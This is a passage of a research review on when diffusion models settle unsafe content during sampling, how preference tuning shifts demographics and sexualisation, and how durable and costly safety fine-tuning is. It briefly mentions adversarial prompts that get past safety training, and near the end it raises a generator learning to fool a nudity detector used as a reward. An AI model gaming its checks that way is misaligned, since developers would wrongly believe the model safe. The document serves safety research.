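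A 16-step run covers the same range as a 50-step run, from pure noise to finished image, but in larger steps. With a shift of 3.0, the last step starts from a noise level of 0.17 in the 16-step run and 0.06 in the 50-step run, and both runs end at zero. Short runs therefore don't miss a late refinement stage that might make pictures safer, perhaps by adding clothes or softening explicit detail.

The longer strides also make the early steps less accurate, and a small error near a point where sampling paths diverge could put the image on a different path. Early errors could therefore raise the unsafe rate, just as missing refinement could.

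The detectors may also respond to how finished the picture looks. A short run can leave fabric or shadow less distinct, so a detector might register more skin. Because these prompts ask for explicit content, a higher rate could also partly mean that more pictures matched the prompt. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

Varying the step size within a run could separate the possible causes. One set of runs would take small steps early and large steps late, and another would do the reverse, with the same starting noises and total number of steps. If the unsafe rate rose only in the runs with large late steps, late refinement would be the likely cause.

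The gap is larger between ordinary models and versions trained to work in very few steps. NudeNet flagged 32.3% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which uses four steps, compared with 24.3% for the model it was trained to imitate. But this training changes the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

### Which kinds of unsafe content are decided when?

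"Unsafe" covers content of very different sizes, from a whole scene to a few strokes on a badge, so a single deadline is unlikely:

| Content | Likely timing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Violent scene | Figures and their arrangement early; blood and wounds possibly later | Inference from layout and local colour |
| Nudity | Body and pose early; clothing around the middle | Inference from layout and accessories |
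| Hateful stereotype | Often still avertible around the middle | Measured with TIDIER, using its own harm score |
| Small hateful symbol | The patch early or in the middle; the symbol possibly late | Inference from size |
| Recognisable face | The face early; the person's identity possibly late | Inference from size |

Whether a scene is violent depends first on who is in it and what they are doing, which in untuned models is mostly settled in the first half of the run. But some pictures are violent only because of a detail, such as red stains on a white dress, and late steps can still change local colour. GuardPaint's late repairs show that violence can be painted over near the end of the run, but they don't show when it is settled in the original model.

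Nudity depends on clothing as well as pose. Changing the prompt usually stops affecting accessories, such as glasses or a hat, around the middle of sampling. Clothing covers more of the picture, so it probably settles no later than accessories do. Ziv and Sharif changed the run length, which changes every step, so their results don't show when nudity is decided.

The most direct evidence is for stereotypes. TIDIER repaired fewer images when the hate was only implied, both with the prompt change alone and with the reference image. This fits the idea that the relation between a person and an object is part of the composition, which is fixed early in sampling. The difference could also arise because a slur is easier to replace in a prompt than a relationship between several words.

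The only timings for small symbols and faces are rough estimates from the spectral formula, which place the deciding details at noise levels of about 0.14 to 0.20. These details are probably decided earlier than that. The prompt may even determine them before the first step. For example, a prompt that names a famous person leaves little doubt about whose face will appear. Age, gender and ethnicity are coarser features, and most of them settle before the last third of the run.

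The safety systems above offer little help with these two cases. GuardPaint's detector has labels only for nudity and violence. TIDIER's database includes hateful symbols, but its per-step results combine all kinds of hate. Khilar's method of restarting paused runs could measure both cases directly by counting how often the same symbol or person reappears.

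## Does preference tuning change safety-relevant content?

Preference tuning can change who appears in a picture, even when only the last sampling step supplies the gradient. In one experiment, last-step training made generated faces younger and more female, and often turned non-white faces white. Tuning aimed at safety can cut nudity and violence sharply, but the best-documented methods train on noise levels from the whole sampling run or change the text encoder. The main experiments don't test how the choice of trained steps affects the number of unsafe images, so the claim that late-step tuning doesn't change unsafe content is an inference.

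### Faces after last-step training

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, tuned a small diffusion model of celebrity faces to PickScore. They used DRaFT with $K=1$, so the gradient passed through only the last sampling step. They generated 1,000 faces from the same random seeds before and after tuning, and used a classifier to estimate each person's age, gender and race.

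The faces tended to become younger and more feminine, and non-white faces commonly became white. Because the seeds were the same, these were changes to particular faces rather than differences between two random samples. But the experiment used the tuned weights at every step, so it doesn't show which steps changed the faces.

Some of the changes may have been to surface features of the face, such as makeup and skin. Mannering and colleagues edited one facial attribute at a time in 100 photographs and measured how the reward scores changed. PickScore's strongest correlations were with attractiveness (0.64) and youth (0.56), and lipstick was also among the top five (0.51). Late sampling steps can smooth wrinkles, redden lips and lighten skin. A classifier might then assign a different age, gender or race even though the shape of the face had hardly changed.

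Even if late-step training altered only texture and local colour, it could change safety-relevant content, because in a fairness audit those alterations would still count as a change in who the pictures show.

The face model has no text prompt and generates only faces, so the size of the effect may differ in a general image model. Mannering and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to HPSv2.1 with AlignProp, which passes gradients through a random number of late steps. The faces' attractiveness scores from a separate network rose during training, as they did for the DRaFT model. The two runs used different models and rewards, so comparing them can't show whether the choice of steps mattered.

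### Which pictures the rewards favour

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, measured sexual content directly, but they kept the generator's weights frozen and used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a reward score. Their generators make an image in one step, so there are no early and late steps to compare. The results show what kinds of images a higher reward score leads to, but tuning might or might not produce the same kinds.

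With prompts such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", raising PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsuitable by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The flag covers everything the classifier didn't rate neutral, including its "low" category, so many of these images may have been only mildly suggestive. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The examples include undressing and sexualised poses, and the changes of pose are changes in composition.

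To test race, the team searched for starting noises that would produce, for example, an Asian woman from the prompt "A photo of a doctor". They then raised each reward and classified the person again. On average, among images that first showed a non-white person, the person was classified as white in 89.2% after raising HPS, 76.1% after raising ImageReward and 36.2% after raising CLIP.

The direction of the change seems to come at least partly from the reward, because when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the reward instead of raising it, the people in the images kept their original race more often. This is evidence against the explanation that these starting noises were so fragile that any disturbance would have returned the model to its usual white doctor. The CLIP figure is the least reliable of the three, because the classifier uses CLIP features and optimisation could have changed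 those features more than the face.

Rewards can also override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO with HPSv2.1 on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". For PixArt-alpha, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, and the HPSv2.1 score also rose. In a smaller set of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 from female to male.

Not every preference reward makes people look more female. In Abdel Magid's experiments, ImageReward turned more than 39% of the images of women into images of men.

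### Gender and ethnicity in video

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tuned the weights of a fast video model on three image rewards, changing only the reward between runs. During training, the model generated each video in a single step, and the reward gradient came from the decoded frames. Single-step training has no separate late stage, so the study doesn't test late-step tuning.

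The prompts for gender specified an ethnicity and one of 42 activities but left the person's gender open. The prompts for ethnicity used the same activities but referred to the subject only as "a person". Three vision-language models labelled the people in each video. On a sample of 400 videos, their labels agreed well with human annotators' labels, more so for gender than for ethnicity.

Cai and colleagues report gender as the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The table converts this to the share of men. The second column gives the reward model's average preference on matched images, where a positive number means higher scores for men.

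| Reward used in tuning | Reward model's gender preference | Men in the videos | White people in the videos | Ethnic groups that appeared, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% | 4 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% | 2 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% | 2 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% | 5 |

The change in gender follows the reward model's preference. Cai's team tested this link by training two new reward models, one on pairs in which the image of a man always won and one on pairs in which the image of a woman always won. Tuning to the first raised the share of men from 90% to 98%, and tuning to the second lowered it to 65%. This is good evidence that the reward causes the shift. Preference tuning can therefore also reduce an imbalance, as it did here with HPSv2.1 and PickScore.

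The share of white people rose from 89% to 93% with HPSv2.1. Cai and colleagues conclude that the balance improved for this group because its over-representation score fell from 0.64 to 0.43. That score is a group's share minus an equal share. They define an equal share as one seventh, but the printed numbers add up only if it is one divided by the number of groups that appeared. That number fell from four to two, so the equal share rose from 25% to 50%, and this alone lowered the score.

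That rise amounts to about 16 videos out of 420 and could be partly chance. The loss of groups also involves few videos. Black and East Asian people appeared in about 12 of the 420 videos before tuning and in none after tuning to either version of HPS.

### Skin tone as a side effect and as a target

Training across the whole sampling run can also narrow the demographics of the people in generated images. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 with policy gradients at five randomly chosen steps out of 50, so early steps got as much training as late ones.

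They measured skin-tone diversity as the distance between the observed shares $p_a$ of four skin tones and an even split:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\big(p_a-\tfrac14\big)^2}$$

$D$ is 0 if the four tones are equally common and 0.87 if every image has the same tone. The last column of the table converts $D$ into the share of the most common tone, assuming the other three are equally common.

| Reward used in tuning | ImageReward score | Object detection score | $D$ | Most common tone, if the rest are equal |
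|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 | 74% |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 | 82% |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 | 66% |
| Both, plus object detection | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 | 68% |

Tuning to ImageReward alone reduced the variety of skin tones, although the training objective included nothing about skin. Tuning for diversity increased that variety but somewhat lowered the other two scores. Training on all three rewards together kept most of the gain in diversity and also improved the other two scores.

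Unlike the usual reward, the diversity reward applies to a group of images, because a single image can't be diverse. For each prompt, the program generates 16 images, sorts them by skin tone and calculates $D$ for the group. All 16 get the same reward, which is higher when $D$ is lower. Because an image that adds a rare tone gets the same reward as the rest of its group, the program has to compare many groups. Zhang and colleagues used 128 prompts per training iteration.

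The training captions left out words for race and ethnicity, and the gains carried over to new prompts about occupations, where $D$ fell from 0.556 to 0.453. That is a clear improvement but still far from an even split. The experiment shows that reward tuning can change who appears in images when training includes the early steps, but it leaves open whether training the late steps alone would have been enough.

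### Pairs of safe and unsafe images

Preference-pair tuning can target unsafe content the same way it targets appeal. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, used a language model to write prompts for 723 harmful concepts, such as homicide. The language model then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful part while changing as little else as possible. The image model generated images from both versions, which gave similar pairs with one unsafe image and one safe one.

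Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss with the safe image as the preferred one, even when the prompt describes the unsafe image. A second term applies the same loss with the safe prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore prompts in general. Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each of seven categories, including hate, violence and sexual content, and merged them into one.

They draw the noise level at random for each example. Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually samples at evenly spaced points on the same scale, so early steps get their full share of the training. The share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe fell a lot:

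| Model and test prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts made like the training set | 51% | 7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, I2P | 36% | 11% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Unsafe Diffusion | 52% | 16% |
| SDXL, prompts made like the training set | 49% | 9% |

People wrote the I2P and Unsafe Diffusion prompts, so the gains aren't limited to the style of the training data. The method also worked against prompts disguised to get past safety training. The most successful attack produced unsafe images 67% of the time on the original model and 12% on the tuned one.

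In the example pictures, the unsafe content is gone but the layout is similar, down to a man's pose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the paired images. If the winner and the loser have the same layout, comparing them doesn't train the model to change the layout at any noise level. So a stable layout isn't evidence that only late steps were trained, and safety-relevant content can change a lot without a new composition.

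The choice of safe image also affects how well the training works. When Liu's team used a black rectangle as the winner for every unsafe prompt, 21% of the images were still unsafe, compared with 7% when they used the matched pictures.

Reinforcement learning can produce similarly large reductions. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) trains a model on images it generates itself and rewards it for moving away from unsafe content. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the number of exposed body parts detected in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts fell from 646 to 15. This result comes from the version with the harshest penalty, which may also affect harmless subjects that resemble the unsafe ones.

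*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) leaves the sampling network unchanged and trains only the text encoder, so that the encoder's output changes a lot for unsafe prompts and little for safe ones. Every sampling step uses this output, so the training affects the image from the first step. On four sets of unsafe prompts, it reduced the number of exposed body parts found by a detector by about 99% compared with the untuned model. ESD, an older method that trains the sampling network, reduced the number by 80% to 87%.

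*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) restricts training by image region instead of by sampling step. It uses maps of the regions that lead a classifier to label an image over-sexualised, and limits the changes to those regions. This protects the rest of the picture more directly than relying on late steps not to change it.

### Removing a concept at chosen steps

Concept removal trains a model to stop drawing a particular thing, such as nudity or an artist's style. Some of these methods train the model only at selected sampling steps. *SPARE* (2026) uses prompt switching to find the steps at which a concept can still be replaced, and trains a LoRA only at those steps. The best steps vary by concept, which agrees with the prompt-switching results for untuned models.

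SPARE then merges the LoRA into the model's weights, so the change affects every sampling step even though training covered only some of them. Ordinary late-step reward tuning has the same mismatch.

*DuMo* (2025) adds a separate module to the network and learns how strongly to apply it in each group of steps and each group of layers. Changes in the first group of steps mainly affected structure, while those in the second and third groups affected style and detail. Changes in the second group contributed a lot to removing the target concept and did little damage to the structure of other content. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) describes a related approach that preserves the model's behaviour in the early steps and reverses the direction of guidance in the middle and late steps.

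It is less clear whether training the middle and late steps removes a concept or just changes how it looks. *DuMo* ranks the steps by how useful they are for removal, but this ranking doesn't show what remains in the picture. The answer probably depends on the concept. Changing how a picture looks is enough to remove an artist's style. The model can remove nudity by keeping the body and adding clothes. A violent act may depend on how the figures are arranged, and changing their colour or texture would not change the arrangement.

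A lower score from a nudity detector doesn't by itself show that preference tuning reduced nudity, because the score would also fall if tuning only blurred the body parts the detector detects.

### Does safety training last?

Developers often train a released model further, for example to give it a new style. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this undoes safety training when the new images are harmless. The researchers used eleven methods for removing harmful content to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 models safer, trained the models on ordinary captioned photographs, and measured how many harmful images the models produced. They report that the safety training often failed, and show examples in which explicit content returned.

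Their robustness score is

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful images, apparently in percentage points. After full retraining on ordinary photographs, $R$ was 0.980 for the most robust method, RECE, and 0.149 for the least robust, Forget-Me-Not. Training with a LoRA usually did less damage. For ESD, $R$ was 0.950 with a LoRA and 0.684 with full retraining.

These scores are hard to convert into amounts of harm because some reported values don't fit the printed formula. Under that formula, 0.5 means no change and a score near 1 means the model became safer. With one method, SalUn, only about 0.2% of images were harmful to begin with, so harm could fall by at most 0.2 percentage points. That would limit $R$ to 0.55, yet the paper reports 0.726 and 1.000. Doubling the formula would make these scores possible, but 1 would then mean no change.

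Under either version, a score of 0.149 means a rise of only about 2 or 3 percentage points. The lowest score in the main comparisons, 0.011 on prompts designed as attacks, would mean a rise of about 5 points. So Alam and colleagues have good evidence that the methods differ in durability, but these rises seem too small to be described as a general safety collapse.

*Erased but Recoverable* (2026) likewise notes that most work on concept removal pays little attention to whether it lasts. The eleven methods in *SPQR* don't include AlignGuard or reward tuning through the last steps, so *SPQR* doesn't show how durable their effects are. Late-step safety training might be easier to undo if it mostly changed surface features, but that is a guess.

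### What safety training costs in ordinary use

Safety training can also make a model worse at harmless requests, and common measures fail to detect much of this decline. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used TIFA, a test that checks a picture's objects, counts, attributes and relations through questions about the picture.

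The original model scored 76.3. The score fell to 71.6 after safety training with DES and to 63.1 with AdvUnlearn, two methods that train the text encoder. By the usual measures, DES had seemed to degrade the model very little. FID improved from 17.23 to 16.23, and the CLIP match to the prompt fell from 26.5 to 25.5.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the problem to the text encoder, which places different prompts closer together after safety training. This may make it harder for the image model to distinguish "three dogs" from "two dogs", for example. Adding terms that preserve the original distances raised the TIFA score to 75.4, while attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% on the untuned model. Most of the loss of prompt fidelity therefore seems avoidable, at least for this kind of method.

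The same explanation may not apply to AlignGuard, because it trains the sampling network. But its tests on ordinary captions also relied on FID and CLIP, and its CLIP score fell by a similar amount, from 33.5 to 32.3. A finer test might reveal a larger decline.

### The case that late-step tuning leaves safety alone

The studies of faces, video, skin tone and safe-unsafe pairs each chose the trained steps in only one way for a given model and reward. None measured how unsafe content differs between early-step and late-step training. To test this directly, researchers could tune copies of one model to the same reward, some through only the last sampling step and others through all steps, until their reward scores matched. They could then count nudity, violence and demographic changes in images generated from the same prompts and starting noise.

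Without such a test, the case for late-step tuning being harmless has to rely on three premises:

1. The early and middle steps settle safety-relevant content.
2. Training at late steps changes how the model behaves only at late steps.
3. Preference rewards don't favour unsafe or less diverse pictures.

If the first two were true, late-step tuning could not alter such content. If the third were true, it would have little reason to.

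Early and middle steps mostly settle the people in a picture and what they are doing. This holds less well for small or local features, including the skin and make-up cues that affect how old or how female a face looks. TIDIER's repairs halfway through the run also suggest that larger content can stay changeable for longer than prompt switching indicates.

The experiments that switched the tuned weights on and off showed that, with ordinary tuning, training on late steps also affects early steps. Using the original weights for the early steps would prevent this, but Mannering's team did not do so, and neither do most tuning methods.

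There is strong evidence that the rewards are not neutral on demographics, with measured effects from tuning the weights in both images and video. For sexual content, the evidence against neutrality comes mainly from changing the starting noise. In that setting, PickScore clearly gives higher scores to more sexualised pictures of women, but it is unknown how much of this carries over to a model tuned through its last step.

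The first two premises would also imply that late-step training can't make a model safer. That is doubtful too, because the book-removal results suggest that a nudity detector might work as a late-step reward. But if the generator only learned to fool the detector, a developer who checked nothing else would wrongly think the model was safe.
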